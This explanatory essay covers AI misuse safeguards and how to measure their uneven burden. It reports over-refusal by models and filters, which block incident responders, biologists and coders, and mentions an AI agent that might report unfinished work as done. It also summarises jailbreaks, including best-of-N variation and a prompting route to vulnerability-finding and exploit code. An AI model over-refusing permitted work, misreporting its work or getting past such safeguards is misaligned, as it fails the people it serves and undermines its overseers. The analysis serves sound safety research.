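# Designing AI safeguards that burden malicious users far more than legitimate ones

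## What does it mean for a safeguard to burden some users more than others?

Companies that offer AI models to the public add safeguards, which are measures that make harmful use harder. A model may refuse a request, or a filter may block it. The company may also watch for misuse, close accounts, or reserve some abilities for customers it has checked. All of these measures burden legitimate users too. A safeguard's differential burden is how much more it burdens malicious users than legitimate ones, and designers want that difference to be large. This is hardest to achieve in biology and cybersecurity, where protective and destructive work draw on the same knowledge.

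Malware that has entered a computer usually needs a way to survive a restart, such as adding itself to the code that runs at startup. MITRE's *Persistence*, an entry in a public catalogue of security techniques, defines persistence as the methods adversaries use to keep access across restarts, changed credentials and other interruptions. An incident responder, who cleans up after break-ins, might find such a program and ask an AI model "how does this persistence mechanism work?" so that she can remove it. An intruder with a copy of the same program might ask the same question to make his own malware last. The question comes from *Defensive Refusal Bias*, in which Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) point out that defenders cannot avoid the attacker's vocabulary.

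A filter that uses only the text has to treat these two people alike, so it must either allow both or block both. A more sophisticated filter couldn't tell them apart either, because nothing in the text distinguishes them.

A dual-use request is one that serves a legitimate and a harmful purpose equally well. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks ChatGPT for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework. The user may be preparing a July 4th display or building explosives. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) uses the question of which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Both a vaccine researcher and someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system need the answer.

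If the filter blocks the persistence question, it wrongly stops the responder, which is a false positive. If it lets the question through, it fails to stop the intruder, which is a false negative. Better filters usually make fewer errors of both kinds, but when the two requests are identical, any filter will make one error or the other.

A user's explanation cannot establish that a request is legitimate, because an intruder can type the same one. Campbell and colleagues studied 2,390 prompts that student defenders wrote during a cyber defence competition, along with responses from three 2024 models. Some prompts included a claim of authorisation, such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side). The models refused 21.8% of these, but only 13.7% after the researchers rephrased them without the claim. One explanation the researchers offer is that the models had learned to associate such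 claims with attackers. Yet whether an activity counts as abuse can depend on authorisation. OpenAI's terms for Daybreak, a programme for vetted security workers, classify dual-use activity as cyber abuse when someone carries it out with malicious intent or without proper authorisation.

### What each kind of safeguard acts on

Trained refusals are built into the model itself, which learns during training to decline harmful requests. It then responds based on the content of the conversation, including whatever users say about themselves. Wybitul notes that users supply all of this context and can invent it. Older training taught models to either comply fully or refuse. For GPT-5, OpenAI based training on whether the answer was safe, rather than the request. Training penalises answers that break the safety policy, more heavily for worse breaches, and rewards the other answers for being helpful.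 When asked for the currents and wiring to set off fireworks from 25 metres away, the older model o3 worked out the figures, while GPT-5 withheld them and offered a checklist for suppliers and a circuit template without numbers. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 was both safer and more helpful than o3 overall, but a licensed pyrotechnician who made this request would still not have received the figures.

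A classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges harmful. It also acts on content, but not only the user's last message. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, as it stood in November 2026, says that its classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory. Text the user never typed can therefore trigger a block, which is a problem for people whose job is to open malicious files.

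Designers can also deliberately set a classifier to block too much. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a safety margin, meaning probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks to miss fewer harmful ones. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, then its most capable generally available model, the classifier blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic moved the boundary between blocked and allowed requests in August 2026.

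Developers decide separately what happens after a classifier flags a request. With a fallback, the system sends the request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. In October 2026, flagged biology requests to Fable 5 went to the weaker Opus 5 and flagged hacking requests went to Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. A fallback uses no more information than the classifier had, but it means a false positive burdens a legitimate user less.

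The case for having Opus 5 answer instead of Fable 5 rests on uplift, which is how much better someone performs a task with an AI system than with their other means. Satellite navigation, for example, gives a tourist a lot of uplift and a local taxi driver hardly any. A student with a question about cells loses little when Opus 5 answers. Someone planning a weapon loses the extra ability they wanted from Fable 5, but unfortunately so does a drug developer.

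Monitoring after the fact can detect patterns of behaviour across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. Espionage and extortion campaigns may also be visible only across many requests. For this reason, in June 2026 Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, even for most organisations that had previously arranged for it to keep nothing. Monitoring might eventually distinguish the responder from the intruder, if her other requests are about cleaning up a network and his are about hiding in one, but only after the model has answered both.

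Providers ban an account based on its record. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists grounds that include repeated violations of the company's usage policy, breaches of its terms, and signing up from a country it does not serve. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts between January and June 2026, with 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals. That is roughly one reversal for every ten appeals, but it doesn't show how many bans were mistaken, because most banned users never appealed. The total also combines would-be criminals with people banned only for signing up from an unsupported country.

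Access tiers are levels of permission, based on identity and sometimes also on stated purpose, that loosen safeguards for users who have passed a check. Wybitul argues for them on the grounds that an identity document, an institutional affiliation or a government certificate is much harder to fake than a sentence in a prompt. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) gives an example in which the default model refuses a request for a working demonstration of a published software flaw, but a verified defender who enters the same prompt gets the code. The content of a request still matters within the tier. Verified defenders could get help with malware analysis, but OpenAI continued to block persistence. The responder's question could presumably pass as analysis, whereas a request to build the mechanism would not.

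### The forms a burden takes

Refused help is the most visible burden. Campbell and colleagues distinguish flat refusals from softer ones, such as advice to consult a professional, and both from generic guidance that leaves out the details a person could act on. Weakened answers are harder to notice than refusals, and a provider can hide the weakening altogether. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported in June that the company had reversed its policy of hiding such limits after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". In a statement quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), Anthropic said that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because users can probe them, while it could target hidden ones more narrowly, with very few false positives. It then called its decision to hide them "the wrong tradeoff". The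 low error rate was a real advantage, but a person who gets a quietly weakened answer may rely on it, when a visible refusal would have let them look elsewhere.

Users lose time when they have to reword a blocked question or wait for a verification or an appeal. This delay does the most harm in an emergency, such as a live intrusion. Campbell and colleagues argue, but did not test, that an AI agent working alone could fare worse than a human defender because it may fail silently and report the job as done.

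Access tiers add paperwork. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* requires extra identification and information about the applicant's professional use, though OpenAI does not expect these checks to stop all misuse. The checks also reduce privacy because they tie a real name to a list of sensitive questions, and Wybitul warns of surveillance and leaks. Stored conversations raise the same worry, but a safeguard's design can change how much privacy users lose. Under Anthropic's September 2026 plan, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, businesses can keep the logs in their own cloud accounts, and the automated monitor sends its warnings to their staff instead of Anthropic's.

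Some safeguards burden users by charging them money. As of November 2026, Anthropic charged for requests that its biology classifier blocked before the model had produced any output, and said this was to disrupt coordinated attacks. It did not charge for such early blocks in cybersecurity. Someone who sends hundreds of variations of a forbidden prompt pays for each one, while a user who has one harmless question blocked by mistake pays once. The fee is fair only where false positives are rare, and Anthropic says it charges in the categories where its false positive rates are lowest.

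The risk of being caught is the most uneven burden. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* commits the company to notifying the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Wybitul expects basic identity checks, which cost under $2 per user, to work mainly by leaving a trail for investigators and deterring people who fear being traced. Honest users have little to fear from either measure unless they are reported by mistake.

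### Requests, people and groups

A safeguard can add little friction on average across requests and still place almost all of it on a few people. Wybitul considers a crude system that demands verification for every question about pathogens, estimates that it would add friction to only 0.85% of all queries, and calls the impact minimal. The impact is minimal as a share of requests, but a virologist might have to deal with verification for most of a day's questions, while a novelist might never encounter it.

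Per-request counts can also overstate the burden on attackers. A classifier that blocks an intruder's first ten attempts and misses the eleventh has blocked most of the requests, but the intruder only had to do some rewording to get through.

Sometimes a burden falls on a whole group. When Anthropic narrowed its biology filter in August 2026, it acknowledged that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research and drug development, however well any one biologist behaved. A tier that depends on certificates can shut out legitimate researchers in countries that do not issue them, as Wybitul concedes. Campbell and colleagues also see a group burden in cybersecurity, because defenders inside organisations depend on models with safeguards while attackers can choose tools without any. Their data cover only the defenders.

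### The aim, and how a safeguard can miss it

A good safeguard reduces harm by burdening malicious users heavily and legitimate users lightly. *Asymmetry by Design*, from the policy think tank IAPS, describes the goal for cybersecurity as giving defenders an asymmetric advantage over attackers. Providers sometimes knowingly place a heavier burden on legitimate users. Anthropic, for example, expected its broad biology filter to frustrate them, but accepted this because misuse could be catastrophic.

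A less obvious failure is a safeguard that burdens criminals heavily and everyone else lightly but doesn't reduce the harm. This usually happens through substitution, when blocked users switch to another model, tool or source that gives the same help. Between 2004 and 2006, for example, 35 US states restricted the sale of cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine, which can be made into methamphetamine. The rules typically capped purchases, moved the medicines behind the counter, and required buyers to show identification and shops to keep a logbook. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) used the different starting dates to estimate the effect. The number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state fell by 36%, but the paper found no rise in the drug's price and no significant change in consumption, measured through workplace and hospital drug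 tests. Users had apparently turned to supplies from outside their state, and imports from Mexico rose at about the same time.

Those laws did some good by reducing the number of home laboratories, which are dangerous and leave toxic waste. Whether they worked depends on which harm they were meant to reduce. Substitution does not always defeat such controls. In *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, Giommoni, Jepsen and Murray reviewed 26 studies in 2025 and judged 14 of 37 controls on drug-making chemicals effective. After a 1989 US law, heroin prices rose by 93%, purity fell by 40%, and supply stayed lower for two to five years. The 23 controls that failed targeted chemicals that producers were not using, small operations, or suppliers who found new sources and routes.

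The most likely substitute for an AI model is another model. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) predicted that many models with strong hacking abilities would soon be widely available, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run beyond the developer's control. If one company's model refuses to answer the persistence question, an intruder can ask one of those models instead. The refusal then prevents only the extra harm that the first model's answer would have enabled. For a question this basic, that may be close to nothing, because MITRE publicly lists hijacking legitimate code and adding startup code among the ways to maintain persistence.

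## How can the difference in burden be measured?

The first step in measuring the difference in burden is to compare a filter's detection rate, the share of malicious requests it blocks, with its false positive rate, the share of legitimate requests it blocks. A filter that blocked requests at random would block the same share of each and burden malicious and legitimate users equally.

*BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening biological designs for danger, reports how often two Anthropic models refused to engage with toxin sequences and with benign ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% of the toxins and 6.6% of the benign sequences, a ratio of 11.5. Claude Sonnet 5 refused slightly more of the toxins, 82.8%, but also 37.6% of the benign sequences, a ratio of only 2.2. Opus 4.8 is clearly better at separating the two classes. Whether its refusals do more good than harm also depends on how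 many people ask about each kind of sequence and how much a refusal hinders them.

### Why rare misuse leads to so many wrong blocks

Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests, 100 of them malicious, and its filter blocks 95% of the malicious requests and 1% of the honest ones. These figures are invented, as are the dollar amounts added below. The filter blocks 95 malicious requests and about 100,000 honest ones, or about 1,050 honest requests for each malicious one. Yet it is 95 times as likely to block a given malicious request as a given honest one.

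By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a blocked request is malicious equal the odds before filtering, multiplied by the detection rate and divided by the false positive rate. Here the odds start at 1 to 99,999, and the filter raises them only to about 1 to 1,050. Even if it caught every malicious request, it would still block about 1,000 honest requests for each malicious one. Cutting this filter's false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would help far more, leaving about 105 honest requests blocked for each malicious one.

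People who hear "95% and 1%" tend to commit the base-rate fallacy by assuming that most blocked requests are malicious. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works out what this means for systems that watch computer networks for break-ins. Its example is a small office network that produces a million log entries a day, about 20 of which come from two real intrusions. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that caught every intrusion could raise only one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events. At one false alarm per 1,000, about 2% of alarms would be real. Several of the detectors Axelsson reviewed raised false alarms 10 to 1,000 times too often. He concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits such a system more than the ability to recognise attacks does.

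Axelsson worried that a human guard might learn to ignore the alarm. An AI provider's filter acts automatically, so false alarms burden honest users instead, and the burden is greater if the response is harsher than a block. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that hackers are such a small share of users that someone who sets off even a good system's alarm may still be more likely to be a normal user than a hacker. A provider that banned everyone who set off the hypothetical filter would mostly ban honest people.

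This problem often doesn't show up in tests. If engineers try the invented filter on 100 malicious and 100 honest prompts, it will block 95 malicious prompts and one honest one, so 99% of its blocks will be correct. On live traffic, fewer than 0.1% of its blocks will be correct. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) warns that precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is misleading whenever attacks are more common in the test than in real life.

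The measured burden also depends on which harmless cases are tested. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested systems that try to detect when an attacker has taken control of an AI agent. One of them scored 0.879 on AUROC, a standard measure of the probability that a detector ranks a random attack above a random harmless case. But when attacks made up 2% of cases, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Its precision, the share of its alerts that were real attacks, was 11.7% if all the harmless cases were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard to tell from attacks. For an AI provider, the hard cases include the incident responder's question about malware, so a test whose harmless cases were all about recipes and homework would not measure the burden on her.

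A provider can raise the proportion of misuse among the cases it checks by checking only where misuse is more likely. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests doing this in defences against AI-enabled fraud by checking only high-value decisions. It also recommends reporting precision for a range of base rates, since the true rate is rarely known.

### Adding costs and substitutes

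Counting errors treats a blocked homework question and a prevented attack as equally important. Comparing them requires a cost for each, and an allowance for attackers who get the same help elsewhere. A safeguard pays for itself when:

(malicious requests stopped) × (share who find no substitute) × (expected harm of each) > (honest requests blocked) × (cost of each)

Suppose that each wrong block costs a user $5 in lost time and that half of the attackers find a substitute. The filter then costs honest users about $500,000 and prevents only half of the 95 malicious requests it stops, or 47.5. Dividing $500,000 by 47.5 gives a break-even value of about $10,500, so the filter is worthwhile only if the average malicious request it stops would have done more expected harm than that. Expected harm is the harm multiplied by its probability, so $10,500 could represent a one in a thousand chance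 of a $10.5 million attack.

| Invented case | Honest requests blocked | Malicious requests stopped | Share with no substitute | Cost of a wrong block | Break-even harm per malicious request stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100,000 | 95 | 50% | $5 | $10,500 |
| 85% fewer wrong blocks | 15,000 | 95 | 50% | $5 | $1,600 |
| 85% fewer wrong blocks, but detection falls to 60% | 15,000 | 60 | 50% | $5 | $2,500 |
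| Nine in ten attackers find a substitute | 100,000 | 95 | 10% | $5 | $52,600 |
| Wrong blocks cost ten times as much | 100,000 | 95 | 50% | $50 | $105,300 |

Break-even compares a filter only with having no filter, so a lower break-even value doesn't show that a looser filter is better than the original. When the filter is loosened and detection falls to 60%, the break-even value is still far below the starting case. Compared with the original, this looser filter saves honest users $425,000 but lets through 35 more malicious requests, 17.5 of them from people with no substitute. It is better only if each of those 17.5 requests would do less than about $24,300 of expected harm.

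The same reasoning applies to making a filter stricter. If blocking another 100,000 honest requests caught just one more malicious one, the harm from that request would have to exceed $1 million to justify the change, compared with a break-even point of $10,500 for the filter as a whole. Providers face this choice when they set a safety margin. Anthropic gave Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier a larger margin than earlier models had. When it redeployed the model with a new classifier, it acknowledged that routine coding and debugging would trigger more false positives.

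A safeguard can burden attackers far more than honest users and still do more harm than good. If each malicious request in the starting case carried $5,000 of expected harm, the filter would prevent about $240,000 of harm at a cost of $500,000. This would happen even though the filter is 95 times as likely to block a malicious request as an honest one, because honest requests outnumber malicious ones by 100,000 to one.

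Published break-even calculations sometimes leave out the cost to honest users. *CivicShield* (2026), a proposed set of defences for government chatbots, estimates that protecting 100,000 queries a month would cost $1,100 to $5,500. If an incident costs $10,000, the defences pay for themselves by preventing one every two to nine months. The estimate covers only computing costs. If the defences also wrongly refused 1% of queries, at the invented cost of $5 each, that would add another $5,000 a month.

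The share of attackers with no substitute shrinks over time. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this by assuming that each attacker has a constant chance of acquiring an adequate substitute at any moment. If the rate is λ per year, the share still without one after t years is e^(−λt). Commey's illustrative rate for sophisticated attackers is 0.95 a year, which leaves 39% without a substitute after one year and 15% after two. With these shares, the break-even value in the starting case rises to about $13,600 after one year and $35,200 after two. Opportunistic misusers have fewer alternatives, so the share of them without a substitute stays close to 100%. A filter may therefore remain worthwhile against them long after sophisticated attackers have acquired substitutes.

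There is some evidence on how quickly substitutes for a safeguarded model appear. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tests as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier, and cost much less to run. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found that safeguards vary greatly between companies, so a blocked user may also be able to switch to another company's model. Neither source measured how many blocked users switch.

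A substitute can also be an ordinary tool. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards, measures what a jailbreak adds to the tools attackers already have. One example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

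### How an average can hide one profession

The starting case assumed that wrong blocks were spread evenly. Suppose instead that 2,000 virologists send 100 requests each and receive 80,000 of the 100,000 wrong blocks. The filter then blocks 40% of their requests and 0.2% of everyone else's, but the overall rate is still 1%. A block also probably costs a virologist more than $5. If each virologist's block costs $50 in delayed work, the total cost rises from $500,000 to $4.1 million, and the break-even value rises from $10,500 to about $86,000.

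Real filters can be just as uneven. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes an earlier version of Anthropic's filters, reports a false positive rate of 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam, and 26.05% on chemistry questions from GPQA, a much harder test written by experts. Larger classifiers generally did better on such questions without losing robustness, so some of this burden comes from the classifier's limited capability and may shrink.

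A cybersecurity practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief said that Anthropic had reported a false positive rate of roughly 5% for Fable 5, but that legitimate security prompts had triggered the safeguards significantly more often in testing. Both could be right, since security work consists largely of borderline requests. A provider could show how the burden varies among users by publishing block rates by profession, or for the 1% of users it blocks most often.

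### Where the numbers come from

The false positive rate is the easiest input to estimate. A provider can take a random sample of its traffic and ask experts to label each request as legitimate or malicious. In the starting case, a sample of 10,000 requests would contain about 100 wrong blocks, enough to estimate the rate at 1%, give or take 0.2 percentage points. But the sample would have only about a one in ten chance of containing a malicious request, and the experts would have to label a million requests to see about ten.

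A provider can also run a new filter on live traffic without letting it block anything, which is called a shadow deployment. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026) did this for a month on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and their filter flagged 0.05% of requests. If malicious requests are as rare as in the invented case, nearly all of those flags were mistakes. A filter's refusal rate on the provider's own traffic can differ from its rate on public data. The researchers had tuned two earlier filters to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but on Anthropic's traffic one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%.

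All of these methods are limited because nobody can observe a user's intent. An expert who labels the question about viral surface proteins cannot tell who sent it. If she labels all such questions harmful, every blocked vaccine researcher counts as a success, which inflates the detection rate and hides false positives. If she labels them all harmless, every blocked malicious user counts as a false positive. The definition of a false positive can also hide the burden on legitimate users. Anthropic counts a false positive when its biology classifier blocks something outside the topics it is meant to cover, and those topics include dual-use virology and toxicology. Blocking a drug developer's question about dual-use virology therefore doesn't count as an error, although it burdens a legitimate user.

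Known attackers are a poor guide to a safeguard's detection rate because they are mostly the ones the provider caught. A filter might stop 95% of them and still miss most careful attackers. The provider's records also omit people who gave up before trying, so they can understate how much the safeguard deters.

Appeals reveal only the mistakes that someone contests. Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 and received 35,000 appeals, about one for every twenty bans (Anthropic, 2025). In the second half of the year, it reversed the ban in 1,700 of 52,000 appeals, or about 3%. This low rate could mean that Anthropic makes few mistakes, that its reviewers seldom change their minds, or that few honest users appeal. Some reversals may also be mistakes, because guilty users can appeal and a reviewer may believe them.

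Surveys can help measure the burden of a wrong block by asking users how long it delayed them and what they did next. They should include people who have left, since the users with the heaviest burden may be the first to go. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its safeguards (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Former users with a grievance are probably keener to reply than those who left for other reasons, which would exaggerate the burden. Attackers are unlikely to answer honestly, so surveys are almost useless for measuring the burden on them.

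To measure the burden on malicious users, providers mostly rely on red teams, which are people they pay to attack their safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues' red team spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the new filter and found one serious weakness, after 30 hours. Unlike a detection rate, these figures show how much effort an attack takes.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose a way to turn that effort into an estimate of harm. First, a red team records how long it takes to get the model to answer each of a set of harmful requests. The provider then adds this time to the time the project would take with an unprotected model. Suppose a novice using the unprotected model would have a 10% chance of success after eight weeks, and getting past the safeguards takes four weeks. With safeguards, the novice would need twelve weeks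 to reach the same chance. Next, experts estimate how many people would try each year, what fraction of them would keep going that long, and how much damage a success would do. Multiplying these together gives the expected harm with safeguards. Repeating the calculation without the four-week delay gives the expected harm from an unprotected model, and the difference between the two is the harm the safeguards prevent.

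This method counts abandoned projects instead of blocked requests, which is closer to what matters. It still depends on experts' guesses about malicious users, who rarely reveal themselves. A red team can also be better or worse than real attackers at getting round safeguards, so Clymer and colleagues would hire people more skilled than the novices they are imitating, to make the estimate err towards caution. Some techniques, such as certain ways round identity checks, are illegal to test, so experts would have to guess how much time they save.

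Randomised trials work well for measuring the burden on legitimate users. A provider could randomly assign accounts to a stricter or looser filter, then compare how many tasks people finish and how many people leave. Harm is too rare to measure this way. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) calculates how much harder harm is to detect in a similar setting, where companies pay outsiders to report software flaws. Platforms can add hurdles to discourage spam, but these also put off honest finders, so criminals may exploit some flaws that nobody reported. In one of the paper's examples, a company could detect the drop in reports after 13 events but would need 112 to detect the change in breaches. Uplift trials can measure how much a model helps someone with a harmful task, but not how many people would attempt it outside the trial.

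The burden on legitimate users is much easier to measure than the burden on malicious ones, so providers may report progress only for legitimate users. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that its new biology classifier had reduced fallbacks by about 85%. It said it had verified that the classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but gave no figure for the harmful requests the classifier missed. A reduction in fallbacks does not by itself show that a classifier has improved, since switching it off would eliminate them entirely. Fallbacks can fall because the classifier has become better at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones, because its developers have loosened it, or because frustrated biologists have stopped asking, and only the first is a clear improvement. To find out which happened, a provider would need to test the old and new classifiers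 on the same harmful requests, including disguised ones, and check whether its mix of users had changed.

### Harms too large to price

A critic might object that this arithmetic is useless for catastrophes. Nobody knows the probability that one blocked request would have led to a pandemic, and the harm is so large that a small change in the estimate reverses the result. Providers can't rely on learning from experience either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that industries such as aviation became safer by learning from accidents, but that this may be impossible if the first accident is irreversible.

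These are good reasons to distrust any single estimate, but a break-even value does not require one. Suppose a pandemic would cost $10 billion, a deliberately low figure. The starting filter then pays for itself if each malicious request it stops had more than about a one in a million chance of causing a pandemic. An expert who cannot give the exact probability might still be confident that it is above this threshold for a request to make a virus more transmissible and below it for a question about cell division.

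Every filter setting implies a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, even if nobody has calculated it. Stelling and colleagues argue that companies that don't state this level still decide it implicitly through the safeguards they choose. They scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies, and all twelve got below 25% on defining the risk they would tolerate.

Treating the harm as unlimited would also justify extreme measures, such as blocking every biology question permanently or closing the service altogether. It also ignores what blocking could prevent: a blocked researcher may have been working on a vaccine for the next pandemic, a loss that $5 per block doesn't cover. Even when the possible harm is very large, the final increase in a filter's strictness needs its own justification. If catching one more malicious request means blocking another 100,000 honest ones, the extra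 blocking is justified only if the chance that that request would cause the $10 billion pandemic is above one in 10,000, about a hundred times higher than the chance required for the filter as a whole.

A range shows the uncertainty in an estimate better than a single figure does. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) multiplies the number of extra attacks that AI makes possible by their success rate and the damage from each. It then checks whether the total exceeds $1 billion a year under three assumptions about baseline harm, from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If the answer is the same across the range, uncertainty about baseline harm doesn't affect the decision.

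The choice of range can still influence the result. Commey compared four ways of releasing an AI model under about 2,000 combinations of assumptions. Keeping the model under the provider's control came out best in 7.7% of the combinations when the ranges were narrow and 32.3% when they were wide. Commey lists six inputs that remain unmeasured, including how quickly attackers find substitutes and how often safeguards block legitimate defensive work. Choosing the most cautious value for each also has a drawback. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative estimates risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily, but they still think an uncertain risk model is generally more useful than none.

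Sometimes a worst-case assumption is enough to settle the question. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* argues that criminals cannot pick up more serious flaws than honest finders stop reporting. If a company's savings from the hurdles exceed the damage criminals would do by exploiting every one of those flaws, the hurdles helped, and there is no need to estimate how many the criminals found. The test never passes a harmful hurdle, but it is inconclusive in many cases where the hurdle did help.

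## What do broad filters cost legitimate users?

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters that it knew were too broad, and revised them several times over the next five months. Those revisions provide real figures for the kind of burden described in the invented cases above.

### The Fable filters from June to November 2026

With earlier models, Anthropic blocked only a narrow set of questions connected to bioweapons. It went further with Fable 5, saying that well-resourced malicious groups might want help with risky research and that its models had become more useful for real scientific work. In one test, Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, predicted how genetic changes would affect the way a simple virus assembles its outer shell. Gene therapies rely on such viruses, but someone with the same skill could also design a dangerous one. Fable 5 therefore passed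 most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. It did the same with hacking requests and suspected distillation, the collection of a model's answers to train a rival model.

Anthropic reported fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions, but the burden on people in the filtered fields was much heavier than that average suggests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, describes tests by the model evaluation company Vals AI. Fable 5 scored 75.14% on the company's overall index when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, and 74.92% when every block counted as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, counting blocks as failures cut the score from 93.18% to 55.56% and moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. These scores imply that the filters blocked between 38% and 44% of the science questions and that Opus 4.8 got at least 84% of the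 blocked ones right, so the fallback made up for most of the loss on these exam questions.

Security workers also complained. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told the trade magazine CSO that Fable 5 had rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. Even Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" in a post that Goldman quoted.

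Anthropic's defence was that waiting for better biology filters would have delayed Fable 5's general release by an estimated weeks or months. Compared with that delay, a biologist who got an answer from Opus lost nothing, and a programmer gained a better model. This defence weakens with time, because after several months the fair comparison is with the filter the company could have built by then.

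In cybersecurity, the safety margin also limits what attackers gain from minor jailbreaks. Anthropic sorts requests by risk, from plainly harmless coding, through probably harmless requests and ambiguous ones such as finding vulnerabilities, to clearly harmful ones such as building a chain of exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws). The classifier is meant to stop the ambiguous and harmful requests, and the margin extends the block to the probably harmless ones. An attacker whose jailbreak gets slightly past the edge of the block therefore gains only low-risk help, and needs a much stronger jailbreak to get help with exploits. Anthropic said at the end of June that all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by then were minor ones of this sort.

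Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said this was routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. But the finding led to US export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model. Before restoring it, the company trained a stricter classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged ordinary coding and debugging more often. By Anthropic's account, programmers took on an extra burden to stop something that posed little danger. The main benefit may have been to help get the model back into use. The 99% figure applies only to the reported technique, not to hacking requests in general.

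In August, by contrast, Anthropic narrowed its biology filter. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block to include detailed descriptions of harmless uses, asked experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. These changes produced the 85% reduction in fallbacks described above. Anthropic expected users to notice the difference mainly in questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework. If the new classifier still caught everything it was meant to catch, about 85% of the earlier fallbacks had affected requests that Anthropic had no lasting reason to block.

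Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, describes the 85% more narrowly, as a fall in blocks on benign questions about elementary biology and medicine. It also says that new cybersecurity safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives than before", but later gives the figure as around 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, the company's coding tool. These are different quantities, because some interventions are correct. Part of the drop came from Anthropic's decision to let the public model look for vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them, which ended blocks that had been correct under the old policy. Anthropic also compared the new safeguards with Fable 5's previous ones, presumably the stricter set from 30 June, so some of the improvement may only have reversed that month's increase.

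Anthropic's definition of a false positive also changed. In August, the company counted harmless requests inside the safety margin as false positives. Fable 5.1's safety document defined them as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block", which could exclude the margin, since Anthropic blocks those requests on purpose. The same document says Anthropic chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking.

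Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so comparing their scores is a more direct way to measure how much the filters reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test for AI agents, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) attributes the difference to the cybersecurity filters' effect on tasks unrelated to hacking. This is plausible because Opus 4.8 finished the tasks that those filters interrupted, which Anthropic says probably lowered Fable 5.1's results. But the announcement gives no margin of error for this test, and on a related science test the standard error was 3.5 to 4.5 points per model, so chance could account for some of the gap.

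Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the model blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic considered its safeguards as strong as the previous model's. The filters still covered both fields, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) directs organisations that do security or biomedical research to apply for Mythos instead. Multiplying the three reductions together would be a mistake because they apply to different quantities: biology fallbacks, interventions per coding session, and blocked requests in early tests.

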